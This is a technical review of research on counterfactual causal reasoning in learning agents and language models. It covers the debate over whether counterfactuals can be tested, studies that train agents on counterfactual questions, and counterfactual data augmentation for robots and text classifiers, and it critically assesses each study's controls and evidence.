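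These scores depend on a second network, trained with labels from the simulator, that converts image features into physical quantities such as joint angles. When the correction was applied directly to the features, scores on the four simulators ranged from 73% to 94%. The researchers also made the disturbances strong enough to cause about half of the variation in outcomes. With weaker disturbances, the ordinary model would have left less of that variation unexplained.

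In another test, hindsight planning, the agent acts once and then receives a goal that a different action would have reached under the same disturbance. The agent picks an action, and the event is replayed in the simulator with that action to test whether it reaches the goal. The counterfactual model succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the same model without the correction.

A planner that used the true simulator succeeded only 14–23% of the time because it had not seen the outcome and so had to average over every disturbance that might have occurred. When the researchers told it the actual disturbance, it succeeded every time. The comparison shows how much one outcome can reveal about an event, not that a learned model outperforms a simulator given the same information.

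The paper also does not test transfer. The models faced the same simulators and kinds of disturbance in training and testing, and every question was about an event that had already happened. The closest the paper comes to adaptation is a test over three consecutive steps. When one fault lasted all three steps, carrying the correction forward raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When a new disturbance arrived at each step, carrying the correction forward changed success by −4 to +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4–15 points because the correction carried the model's own errors forward.

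So the correction helps future decisions when the hidden noise persists. In that case, an agent could also treat the fault as part of the hidden state and estimate it from experience, which requires only level 2 knowledge. Engineers have long done something similar with "disturbance observers", which estimate an unknown force from a controller's recent errors. The new rule has the advantage of working with an existing image-based model, without a separate model of the fault.

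### Can anyone test a level 3 claim?

All of these methods depend on an assumption that the agent's own data cannot confirm. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Philip Dawid (2000) argued for avoiding counterfactuals because nobody can observe them or check the assumptions made about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He argued that choosing a treatment requires only the distribution of outcomes under each option, which is level 2 knowledge. He allowed that counterfactuals matter for questions about what caused an outcome that has already occurred.

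In *Comment*, a reply published alongside Dawid's paper, Pearl considers whether a person's headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. He treats the question as shorthand for a prediction that aspirin will help this person with the next headache. One can test that prediction by following people through many headaches, provided their relevant characteristics stay the same. He adds that if a counterfactual matters, it must affect some decision, and the success of that decision is then a test of the counterfactual.

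The argument about repeated headaches works only when the hidden noise lasts, as with a person's metabolism or a miscalibrated servo. If the noise is new each time, the claim about the past headache implies nothing about the next one. The argument about decisions is weaker, because a harm-averse doctor choosing between the two treatments with 80% survival would never learn from survival figures that they had chosen the wrong one.

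*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, agrees with Dawid that claims about the joint distribution of outcomes under different treatments are metaphysical, since data can only place bounds on that distribution. But it rejects his view that claims about the distribution of outcomes under each treatment separately are also metaphysical, because data can refute them.

#### Keeping to testable counterfactuals

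Another reply is to sort level 3 questions by whether experiments can answer them. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) give an algorithm that takes a causal graph and a counterfactual. The algorithm either expresses the counterfactual in terms of experimental results or fails, and they prove that it fails only when no such expression exists. For example, a doctor may ask how a patient who took one dose of a drug would have done on another dose, given how an intermediate symptom responded to a second drug. For the graph in their example, experiments can answer this question, but they cannot determine the coupling itself without an assumption such as monotonicity.

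But a graph can contain untestable claims. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, therefore define two kinds of graphical model whose claims could all, in principle, be refuted by experiment. One covers recorded intentions, as in counterfactual randomisation, and the other also covers experiments that send different values of a variable to different mechanisms. Each has a complete set of rules for deriving answers.

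Neither kind of model can express how the outcomes of two actions are coupled. Dawid's objection therefore doesn't apply to them, but they also can't answer questions about the boat, the two grips, or any other case in which an agent sees the result of one action and asks what would have happened under another. Yang and Bareinboim present this as a trade-off and recommend the weakest model that can answer the question at hand.

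#### When the noise is not real

Pearl assumes that some hidden variable always explains why one case turned out differently from another. Beckers (2025) sides with Dawid in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, arguing that even simple settings can contain chance that no realistic variable would remove. But he does not conclude that counterfactuals are meaningless. He argues that if a model includes every real cause, the outcomes of different actions must be independent, since nothing is left to connect them.

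Suppose the lamp contained no coin and lit at random half the time. Seeing it dark with the switch at 1 would then give no information about what would have happened with the switch at 0, and the chance that it would have lit there would be 1/2. For noise of this kind, the level 3 answer is the same as the level 2 answer, so an agent gains nothing by asking the level 3 question.

The random numbers in Gumbel-max mechanisms often don't correspond to anything in the world. When they don't, the mechanisms' answers about single cases are much less trustworthy than answers about a real disturbance, such as a current.

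Dawid has not given up the argument. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls a proposal by Pearl and others for choosing treatments "dangerously misguided". But for questions about the causes of past events, *The Probability of Causation* (2017) concedes that there is currently no alternative to modelling counterfactual outcomes. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

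### Counterfactuals for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by producing text, and the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a list of probabilities. The agent's developers can see these probabilities and record the random draws, so abduction looks easy. Researchers usually treat the sampling as a Gumbel-max mechanism and reuse its noise in a different situation.

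The difficulty is that the same token can mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* gives the example of a text adventure in which the agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual asked about is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise from the bear scene makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, so an agent that was cautious with the bear is predicted to be reckless with the lion.

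The paper addresses this by carrying over the meaning of the action. Its method labels each option as cautious or courageous, infers from the first scene that the agent leaned towards caution, and raises the probability of the cautious options in the second. In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the meaning more consistent than reusing the noise token by token. But a person or another language model has to decide which features count, and a different choice could give a different counterfactual. More consistent counterfactuals are also not necessarily accurate, and the tests do not show what the agent "really" would have done.

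All of this concerns the agent's own choices, but to learn from a failed attempt, an agent also needs to know how its surroundings would have responded to a different action, for example whether a customer who ignored one email would have answered another. The customer's mood and workload are hidden noise that no developer can log. The effects of the email and the mood don't add up over any short time step, so the rule that works for boats has no obvious counterpart here.

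## Do agents trained on counterfactual questions generalise better?

A trainer who controls a simulator or computer program knows the hidden noise in every case, so they can ask an agent counterfactual questions and grade its answers. To test whether this practice makes the agent robust, one could train two copies on the same budget, one with counterfactual questions and the other with interventional ones, and then compare them in a changed environment. None of the studies in this section does all of this, but they show that agents can learn level 3 reasoning and how far the skill carries over to unfamiliar problems.

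### An early comparison of the levels

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a neural network could learn causal reasoning from reward alone, without built-in rules of causal inference. They used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a recurrent network (one with a memory) on a long series of related tasks. After enough training, the network can learn a new task within a few steps using only its memory, while its weights stay fixed.

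Each task used a random causal graph with five variables. Every possible arrow had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, where 0 meant no arrow. A variable's value was the weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One variable without causes was always hidden, so it could confound the others.

The agent first had four information steps. In the interventional version, it chose a visible variable at each step, set it to 5 and observed the others. In the single quiz step that followed, the environment set a random visible variable to −5. The agent had to pick the variable with the highest value, and its reward was the value of the variable it picked. On average, picking at random earns −1.25, and picking at random from the variables not set to −5 earns 0.

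Dasgupta and colleagues trained eight copies of each type of agent and tested them on 408 graphs. None of these graphs had appeared in training, even with relabelled variables.

One agent had only level 1 data. It could observe cases in which a chosen variable happened to equal 5, but could not set the variable. It still earned more reward than the best strategy based on correlations alone. That strategy goes wrong when the environment forces an effect down to −5, because it treats the cause as having moved too, when the cause has stayed where it was. The interventional agent did only marginally better than the level 1 agent overall (p = 0.06), but clearly better when the hidden variable was a confounder, which is where level 1 data should fall short.

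The counterfactual agent had the same four interventions, but the environment stored the noise from the last information step and reused it in the quiz. The agent therefore had to work out which variable would have been highest on that step under a different intervention. It earned more than the interventional agent (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), but only when two or more variables tied for the highest expected value.

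Suppose X has an arrow with weight −1 to both Y and Z. On the last information step, the agent sets X to 5 and sees Y at −4.9 and Z at −5.1, so the noise is 0.1 in Y and −0.1 in Z. If the quiz sets X to −5, Y and Z both have an expected value of 5. But with the same noise, Y is 5.1 and Z is 4.9, so an agent capable of abduction picks Y. When the expected values differ, the gap is usually far larger than the noise, and abduction adds nothing. Even when two variables tie, if each carries only its own noise, picking the better one raises the reward by only about 0.06 on average, in this example from 5 to 5.06.

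The network had learned to do abduction on graphs it had never seen, a notable result for an agent trained only on reward. But this doesn't show that counterfactual training made the agent more robust. Although both agents trained for the same number of steps, their quizzes differed. Only the counterfactual agent's quiz reused noise that the agent had observed. The interventional agent faced fresh noise, so it had no information to break a tie, however well it had learned.

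The test graphs also came from the same family as the training graphs, with the same number of variables, possible weights and amount of noise. A test of robustness would change one of these and then give both agents the ordinary quiz. The counterfactual agent would have no obvious advantage there, because the noise it remembered would no longer apply.

### Counterfactuals from examples in a prompt

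A language model can often learn a pattern from examples in its prompt, without a change to its weights. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether small sequence models could learn to answer counterfactual questions this way. They trained the models on numbers because the right answer to a question about text is often unclear.

Each sequence listed pairs of numbers that followed the rule y = βx + u. The slope β was the same throughout a sequence but changed between sequences, and each pair had its own noise u. The sequence ended by pointing to one earlier pair and giving a new value of x. The model had to predict the y that this pair would have had with the new x:

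y_new = y_old + β(x_new − x_old)

This is the usual correction for additive noise, except that the model must first estimate β from the other pairs. The correction is valid here because the researchers generated the data with additive noise and trained the models on the true counterfactual answers.

A transformer like GPT-2 and three kinds of recurrent network all learned the task. The transformer was the most accurate and needed the fewest examples. Without attention, the part of a transformer that looks up information from earlier in the sequence, it did no better than always predicting the average. Spreading eight attention heads over more layers reduced the error, probably because the model has to find the right pair, estimate the slope and combine the results in successive steps.

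Miller and colleagues also show why this approach extends beyond straight lines. If one can recover the noise from x and y, the counterfactual is a function of x, y and the new x. Suppose the outcome was 6, and its predictable part was 2 but would have been 5 under the new x. If the noise is added to the predictable part, it was 4, and the counterfactual outcome is 9. If the noise multiplies the predictable part, it was 3, and the counterfactual outcome is 15. The answer therefore depends on the type of mechanism, which the model learns from the training answers. Transformers trained separately on multiplicative noise and on two kinds of curve also learned to answer the questions to some degree.

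In a harder task, the models were given one history of a predator and a prey population subject to random disturbances, and had to predict how both populations would have developed from different starting numbers under the same disturbances. The transformer had no advantage on this task. A simple recurrent network had the lowest error, although the differences were within the margin of uncertainty.

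The hidden noise was fixed in all of these tasks, so they do test level 3 reasoning. The test of generalisation was mild. Some models were trained on sequences with normally distributed parameters and tested on sequences with uniformly distributed ones, but the causal structure and type of question stayed the same. More varied training data reduced the error both with and without this shift.

However, varied data can also help an interventional learner, and the main comparisons are between network designs rather than between counterfactual and interventional training. An easy control would be to train a network on the same sequences but draw fresh noise for the final answer. That network would also have to estimate the slope. If it performed equally well on unfamiliar slopes, the counterfactual part of the training would have contributed nothing to robustness.

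### Practising on short programs

Vashishtha and colleagues wrote programs with a hidden random number, which strong language models struggled with in 2025. They also wrote word problems with a hidden quantity. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88. What would eleven have cost? Six discounted trays come to $350.88 before the fee, so the fee is $0.50 per tray and eleven would have cost $648.78. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when the text stated the quantity and 68.6% when it did not. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95.1% and 82.2%, respectively. Both models date from 2024, so these results don't show how large the gap is for current models.

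The researchers then tried to improve three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward only if its final answer is exactly right. All the training problems were counterfactual questions about programs with simple if-else branches. The 7-billion-parameter model then gave fully correct answers at these rates:

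| Test programs | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer, with more nested branches | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden numbers instead of one | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning also improved all three models on the word problems, although they had practised only on code, while supervised fine-tuning did not help there. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalises poorly and reinforcement learning generalises well. This is a little harsh on fine-tuning, which improved all three models on longer programs and on programs with three hidden numbers. For the smallest model, it also beat reinforcement learning on familiar programs, by 44.4% to 20.2%. The claim about reinforcement learning needs a caveat too, since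 the best retrained model still failed on about nine in ten programs with while loops.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had o4-mini rate each written solution for its plan and its calculations. The models trained by reinforcement learning got the highest ratings for planning, and many of their remaining errors were calculation slips. But the rating scheme gave low marks to solutions that tried every possible value of the hidden number. If the number must be between 2 and 8, trying all seven values and keeping those that fit the observed output is a valid form of abduction. The planning scores therefore partly measure whether a model used the preferred style.

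A larger problem is that Vashishtha and colleagues had no interventional control, such as a copy of each model trained on the same programs for the same number of steps but with the hidden number revealed. Without one, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning abduction and how much from practice at tracing code. Success on word problems suggests that the models learned something fairly general, but that could be skill at working through calculations. It would help to know whether training improved accuracy more when the fee was hidden than when it was given.

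The test questions varied the kind of problem but all kept the hidden number fixed. No model had to act in an environment whose mechanisms or hidden noise had changed since training, so the results are evidence about transfer between reasoning tasks, not about distribution shift.

### Which causal links carry over

Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, looked more closely at what a language model can infer about one causal link after training on others. Suppose a faulty valve raises the pressure in a tank, and high pressure sets off an alarm. The paper distinguishes these kinds of transfer:

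- Common cause: the model trains on how the valve affects one outcome, and the test asks how it affects another.
- Common effect: the model trains on one cause of the alarm, and the test asks about another cause.
- Inductive: the model trains on valve to pressure and pressure to alarm, and the test asks about valve to alarm.
- Deductive: the model trains on valve to alarm and one of the shorter links, and the test asks about the other short link.

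Fine-tuning carried over much better in the inductive direction than in the deductive one, as expected from the structure of the problem. To get from the valve to the alarm, the model only has to chain two links it has practised, although this can go wrong if the valve also affects the alarm directly. Working backwards is harder because the end result may not determine the link in the middle. If the alarm would have sounded anyway, we can't tell from its sound whether the valve changed the pressure.

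This casts some doubt on the hope that counterfactual training teaches agents mechanisms. An agent needs to know the separate causal links to relearn only the one that has changed, and training on the relation between an action and a distant outcome seems to be a poor way to learn them.

Hüyük and colleagues also trained on pairs of questions about the same case, one about what happened and one about what would have happened without the cause. Scoring the two kinds of question separately can miss a complete failure to relate them. For example, a model might always predict correctly whether the alarm goes off when the valve is faulty, but always get it wrong when the valve is working. If half the valves are faulty, the model answers half the factual questions and half the counterfactual ones correctly. But it never gets both right for the same case, so it can't determine whether the fault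 was necessary for the alarm.

However, the questions state all the relevant circumstances of a case, which fixes the hidden noise and leaves nothing to infer. By Vashishtha and colleagues' test, these are level 2 questions in counterfactual wording, so the study cannot compare level 3 with level 2 training. The transfer tests introduced a different causal link rather than a changed environment.

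### Agents that write their own counterfactuals

Later work uses counterfactuals to help an agent improve with experience. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three parts, all based on the same language model. A Solver answers a question about a case, such as whether a hospital patient will survive. A Proposer writes a counterfactual note about the case, and a Verifier checks the note's plausibility against reference material such as clinical guidelines. If the note is accepted, the Solver reads it and reconsiders its answer. Only the Proposer is trained, while the Solver improves by drawing on a growing memory of notes.

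In one case, the Solver identified severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and put the patient's chance of death at 85%. In a note, the researchers asked whether the cause might be a reversible metabolic problem rather than ongoing shock. The Solver lowered its estimate to 14%, and the patient survived.

Training the Proposer on about 3,000 counterfactual examples let the unchanged Solver predict deaths in hospital nearly as well as a Solver fine-tuned on 41,886 ordinary examples. The notes also helped more on harder predictions. When the researchers used the same first 24 hours of each patient's records to predict death within one, three or seven days, a standard measure of how well the predictions rank patients by risk rose by 4.65, 6.57 and 6.62 points, respectively.

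The study suggests that a good counterfactual should often leave the answer unchanged. If a doctor's diagnosis would change without a certain scan result, that does not make the diagnosis wrong, because the scan result is real. The gain in accuracy equals the share of all answers changed from wrong to right minus the share changed from right to wrong, so the Proposer should not be rewarded for every changed answer. On a set of diagnostic questions, accuracy improved when the training examples increased from 400 to 533, entirely because correct answers were no longer overturned. The number of corrected errors stayed at 36.

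The evidence for transfer is weak. When the researchers applied stored notes to unseen business questions, accuracy rose from 56.48% to 57.61%, and the confidence interval for the gain included zero. Most notes confirmed the answer to the original question and contained numbers specific to it, which may explain why they helped little with new ones.

It is also doubtful how much of this is level 3 reasoning. Han and colleagues formally define an intervention as leaving the background variables unchanged, but they use no causal model to compute what would have happened to a particular patient. Instead, the Proposer writes text and the Verifier judges whether it is plausible, so nothing guarantees that the background variables stay fixed. Some notes also hide a test result or change when it arrives, which alters what the Solver knows but not what happened to the patient.

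Where the researchers compared them, the system beat both a memory of past experience without counterfactuals and a fixed collection of counterfactual notes. The main comparisons do not include a Proposer trained on the same number of interventional notes, such as predictions of what a treatment would do. Such notes might have worked just as well. The Proposer learns from cases with known outcomes and from the Solver's mistakes, so it may help mainly by pointing out where the Solver tends to go wrong.

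### Correcting the causal model instead of the answer

An agent can also succeed for the wrong reasons. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Chang, 2026) describes a warehouse where packages fall from red shelves 70% of the time because those shelves stand near a busy loading dock. An agent may conclude that red shelves cause falls and do well by avoiding them, until someone rearranges the warehouse. If it put a red shelf far from the dock, it would find that packages fall from it only 10% of the time.

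Chang proposes "epistemic regret minimisation", which penalises the difference between the predicted and observed effects of an intervention, even when the agent has completed its task. Epistemic regret is thus an error in the agent's causal model rather than a loss of reward. Chang proves that under certain assumptions, including that mechanisms stay the same, an agent learns the correct interventional distribution after enough interventions. This is level 2 knowledge, and the method uses no counterfactuals about individual cases.

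The experiments are simpler than the proposal and involve no training. The models only answer questions about 1,360 written scenarios in which a correlation suggests a false causal claim. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the false claim in 17.3% of scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9%. The last two date from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. Strong models seem to avoid most of these level 2 traps. But the correct answer is "no" in every scenario, so a model that rejected all causal claims would get a perfect score. The low error rates may therefore partly reflect caution.

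Chang then challenged the models on the scenarios they had got wrong. GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its errors when asked "Are you sure?" and 77.6% when told the flaw in its reasoning, such as selection bias. The description of the flaw came from the benchmark's answer key. The model could therefore use accurate criticism of its reasoning, but an agent at work would first have to find the flaw itself or have someone point it out.

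### When agents ignore level 2 knowledge

An agent may also have the right causal information but not use it. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies agents that work across connected services, such as a shop's payment, stock and delivery systems. In an agent's logs, payment may always come before shipment. Payment might authorise shipment, or a hidden trigger might cause both.

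Song and Cai prove that if such a hidden trigger exists, a world model fitted only to the logs keeps a minimum error about the effects of actions, however much data it has. These errors add up in long plans. If each link from one service to the next has at least a 6% chance of error, a plan that passes through ten services goes wrong at least 43% of the time. Interventions solve the problem. They take the agent from level 1 to level 2, which already gives it much of what people hope to get from causal knowledge.

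The experiments with language-model agents were less encouraging. On tasks that required calls to software tools, agents succeeded in 3.61% of trials with no causal information, 4.64% with a list of causal links that Song and Cai's method had discovered, and 5.67% with a list of the true links. Song and Cai call this their clearest positive result outside synthetic data. But if the 582 trials were evenly divided, these rates amount to 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 194, so the trend could easily be chance.

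In customer-service conversations for a shop, agents did worse with the lists of causal links than without them. Adding a short reminder to focus on the customer's main goal reversed this. In a text-based household game, agents succeeded 30%, 45%, 20%, 35% and 40% of the time as the researchers raised the share of correct links in the list from none to all. The lack of a clear trend suggests that the agents mostly ignored the list. Most of these figures come from a single run, so they are better evidence that agents can overlook causal information than of how often they do.

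This makes any gain from counterfactual training harder to interpret. An agent may improve because it learned something at level 3, or because it began to use level 2 knowledge it already had. If one sentence about the customer's goal can turn a harmful list of causal links into a helpful one, a fair control needs the same reminders and the same opportunity to reconsider. The notes in Han and colleagues' system may work partly in this way, by drawing the Solver's attention to evidence already in the patient's record.

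## Do counterfactual training examples make policies more robust?

A trainer can add counterfactual examples to an agent's training data instead of asking the agent counterfactual questions. The trainer takes a recorded situation, changes one part of it, works out what would have followed, and trains the agent on the result as if it had happened. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation. It shows the agent situations missing from its own experience, which might help it when the environment changes.

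If the agent improves, the level 3 content may not be the reason, because the counterfactual examples also make the training data larger and more varied. Engineers already get some of that variety through domain randomisation, which means training robots in simulators with randomly changed lighting, textures and object positions. To find the cause of a gain, researchers have to compare training on the counterfactual examples with training on an equal number of other new examples.

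### Recombining two recordings

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, a method for environments made up of separate objects that may occasionally affect each other but are independent most of the time. Billiard balls, for example, influence each other only when they collide.

Suppose two pucks slide along a track, and an agent has recorded one time step on each of two occasions. Positions are in centimetres from the left end:

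| | Puck A | Puck B | Gap at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 | 20 → 23 | 80 → 78 | 60 |
| Recording 2 | 50 → 51 | 25 → 29 | 25 |

CoDA builds a new example as follows:

1. Check that the pucks are independent in both recordings. A function called a mask takes the state and the action, and lists which objects can affect which others in the next step. In one robot experiment, Pitis and colleagues simply treated objects more than 10 cm apart as independent. Both recordings pass that test.
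2. Swap one puck's whole transition. If B's movement from recording 1 replaces its movement in recording 2, A moves from 50 to 51 while B moves from 80 to 78.
3. Apply the mask to the new starting state. The pucks are now 30 cm apart, so they are still independent and CoDA keeps the example.

The opposite swap would put A at 20 and B at 25. At that distance they might collide, and neither recording shows what a collision would do, so CoDA rejects the example.

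If the agent's action pushes puck A, the action stays paired with A's transition. The reward must be recomputed for the new combination, using a known or learned reward function. When no simple distance rule is available, Pitis and colleagues train a neural network to predict the next state and read the mask from its attention weights, which indicate the objects the network used for each prediction.

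The number of possible examples grows very quickly. In a simulation with four objects and 2,000 recorded steps, if 80% of the steps involve no collision, those 1,600 steps could produce 1,600⁴ combinations, or about 6.5 trillion.

### In what sense is this level 3?

The new example answers a level 3 question about where puck A would have gone in recording 2 if B had been at 80 cm. CoDA copies A's actual movement, so the example preserves the effect of any hidden bump in the track that affected A in that recording. CoDA doesn't need abduction because B has no influence on A at that distance. It therefore answers only the easiest kind of counterfactual, where the change doesn't affect the outcome. B's movement comes from the other recording, along with that recording's noise.

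Training then removes the level 3 content. The agent receives each example separately, without any link to the recordings it came from, so it can learn only how likely each next state is for a given state and action, which is level 2 knowledge.

In a variation on machine B, a hidden coin sends puck A left or right, and moving puck B to the other half of the track reverses the direction. A mask learned from average movements would miss this influence, because A goes left half the time wherever B is. Whenever a swap moved B to the other half, CoDA would get A's counterfactual movement wrong. But the new examples would still show A going left half the time, which is correct for either position of B. The agent would therefore have a good training set even though many of its counterfactuals were false.

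Pitis and colleagues also count domain randomisation that changes textures and camera positions as a form of counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA), because these changes don't affect the physics.

### Faster learning, then new tasks

CoDA's main results concern faster learning. In one experiment, agents learned a simulated game of Pong from a fixed set of recordings. With 25,000 recorded steps, they succeeded 13.2% of the time, and adding an equal number of CoDA examples raised this to 43.8%. With 250,000 recorded steps, adding CoDA examples raised the success rate from 78.2% to 85.0%. Pitis and colleagues estimate that CoDA helped about as much as doubling the real data. The agents were tested in the same environment that supplied the recordings, so these results do not show robustness to a changed environment.

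The CoDA paper also reports a control that swapped objects at random without checking for independence. A network learning to predict the next state from 2,000 recorded steps improved slightly with random swaps and much more with proper CoDA examples. So variety alone was not enough for the larger improvement, and the examples also had to obey the environment's physics. However, the control did not test policies, and obeying the physics is a level 2 requirement.

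Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, went on to test agents on tasks outside the training data. MoCoDA invents new combinations of object states and actions, then predicts the results with a learned model that respects which objects can affect which others. In the hardest test, a simulated robot had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table with a long hook. Its recordings showed only one box being swept at a time. These are the success rates for two algorithms that learn from fixed recordings:

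| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| With MoCoDA examples | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| With MoCoDA examples spread evenly over box positions | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| The same even spread, but a model without the causal structure | 15.3% | 26.0% |

This is a large gain on a task that the agent had never seen, and much of it depends on causal structure. But Pitis and colleagues state that MoCoDA does not do counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense, because it samples whole transitions from scratch instead of inferring the noise in a recorded one. The mechanisms also stayed the same. Only the goal and the arrangement of the boxes were new, and Level 2 knowledge is enough for that kind of change.

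A simpler experiment included random examples as a control, which the hook task lacked. An agent had recordings of movement along two sides of a square and had to learn to cross it diagonally. Using TD3-BC, it took an average of 40.0 steps with the recordings alone, 26.1 with randomly chosen states and actions added, and 20.7 with the best version of MoCoDA. Random examples gave 72% of the improvement with TD3-BC, and 75% and 79% with two other algorithms designed for fixed recordings. With a fourth algorithm, designed for agents that can still explore, random examples worked best. The same causal model predicted the results in every case, so the comparison shows how much the choice of situations mattered but not how much the causal model contributed.

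### Edited sentences

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tried a similar idea on text, with people writing the examples, in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They asked people to edit film reviews just enough to turn a positive review negative, or the reverse. If "a gripping western" becomes "a tedious western", a classifier can no longer do well by treating "western" as a sign of a positive review. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones and vice versa, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

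These examples are counterfactual only in the loose sense. They also add training data, so Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the extra data alone explained any benefit. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Those trained on edited examples generalised no better than those trained on a similar number of ordinary examples, and were sometimes less robust. *Efficient Classification with Counterfactual Reasoning and Active Learning* (2022) notes the same problem and suggests editing the examples that a classifier is least certain about.

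Joshi and He (2022) explain why narrow edits can fail. The words that editors change tend to be reliable clues, but a model may learn to depend on them and neglect equally reliable clues that the editors left alone. If the editors mostly replaced adjectives, for instance, a classifier might overlook a complaint about the plot. Joshi and He conclude that edits need to be more diverse.

Counterfactual examples have a better record where training data are scarce. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a method that helps programs recognise names in text by replacing one name with another of the same type, such as one city with another. This improved generalisation when there were few training examples, though any sensible source of variety would probably help most in that case. The survey also describes a translation method whose wording is closer to level 3. Its aim is to work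 out how a translated phrase would have read if the original phrase had been different and everything else had stayed the same. But the method uses language models to supply the new phrases and does not infer the noise behind the original translation.

### Is random variation just as good?

D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) compare carefully chosen examples with random ones in *It's Not Just More Demos*. They trained simulated robots to imitate demonstrations recorded in tidy scenes, where the robots succeeded about 90% of the time. Changing the lighting or background, or adding irrelevant objects nearby, cut success to about 30%, although the correct movements were the same.

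D'urso and colleagues test a policy by rendering the same moment with a different appearance and measuring how much the policy's chosen action changes. The action should not change, so a large difference reveals a weakness. To repair the policy, they pick a small set of examples that covers different kinds of wrong response and train the policy to give the original action in each.

With 20 chosen examples, success at passing a cube between arms rose from 30% to 96%, compared with 56% for 20 random examples from the same pool. At stacking cubes, 30 chosen examples raised success from 32% to 76%, and 30 random ones raised it to 60%. Large random sets did better still, reaching 100% on passing and 89% on stacking, and transferred best to colours, shadows and distracting objects that had not appeared in training. So choosing examples well saves a lot of data, but random variation does at least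 as well when there is enough of it. These figures are averages over only three training runs. All the examples are of the same kind, so the comparison cannot show whether counterfactual content matters.

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) instead compares sources of failure examples for training reward models, which score how well a robot is doing and so need to recognise failures. Failures that people demonstrated by guiding the robot's arm were the most useful but took a long time to record. Videos of people and simulated failures were almost as useful when there were more of them, although adding even more did not consistently help. The study covers five tabletop tasks on one type of robot. The similar results from such different sources suggest that examples don't have to show exactly what would have happened, but the study did not test this directly.

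### The same instruction, a different action

The robots in D'urso and colleagues' study had to keep doing the same thing when the scene changed, but it is often harder for a robot to recognise that it should do something else. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One such policy, π0.5, may put a bowl on a cabinet, as it did in training, when told to put a plate there. Of 381 runs with altered instructions or scenes, 69% followed a familiar behaviour and only 4% produced incoherent movement.

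The policy was using its cameras. In nine runs, Chen and colleagues swapped the requested object with another, then moved that other object 10 cm from the requested object's usual position. All nine times, the policy reached smoothly for the wrong object in its new position.

They attribute this to the training data, in which each instruction goes with roughly one movement. A policy that chooses the movement from the instruction alone therefore fits the data as well as one that checks where everything is. More data of the same kind did not help. Further trial and error in the training scenes did not help either, because an agent learns little about a distinction by acting in an environment that never requires it to make that distinction. After a round of reinforcement learning, success stayed within 4 percentage points of its earlier level on every test that called for a different action.

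#### Paired examples and the paired loss

Chen and colleagues add examples in which the same instruction requires a different action. They take a demonstration, mirror the scene, and transform the path of the robot's hand to match. A controller then carries out the new path in the simulator, and they keep the recording if the task succeeds. Each pair consists of one instruction ℓ, two scenes s and s′, and two correct actions a and a′. The training loss for a pair is

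L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

where L is the usual penalty for departing from the demonstrated action. Both halves of the pair contribute to the same update of the network.

They tested the policies on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar simulated tasks. These are the success rates when objects had swapped places, averaged over three training runs:

| Group of tasks | Original demonstrations | Mirrored demonstrations added | Mirrored demonstrations and paired loss |
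|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Object | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Goal | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| Long | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% |

The middle column shows the control, which used the same extra data without the paired loss. On average, the new data raised success from 36% to 56%, and adding the paired loss raised it to 59%. When the task itself changed, the new data raised average success from 21% to 30%, but adding the paired loss did not help (28%). None of the swapped scenes closely matched a mirrored one, so the policies had not simply memorised the test layouts.

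The small gain from the paired loss cannot come from level 3 content. The paired loss adds the losses on two scenes, so its average over the whole dataset depends on which examples the dataset contains, not on how they are paired. Pairing can still change how training proceeds, because each update has to fit both scenes at once. It also changes the balance between original and mirrored examples, and both halves of a pair share the random numbers used in training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison measures all these effects together.

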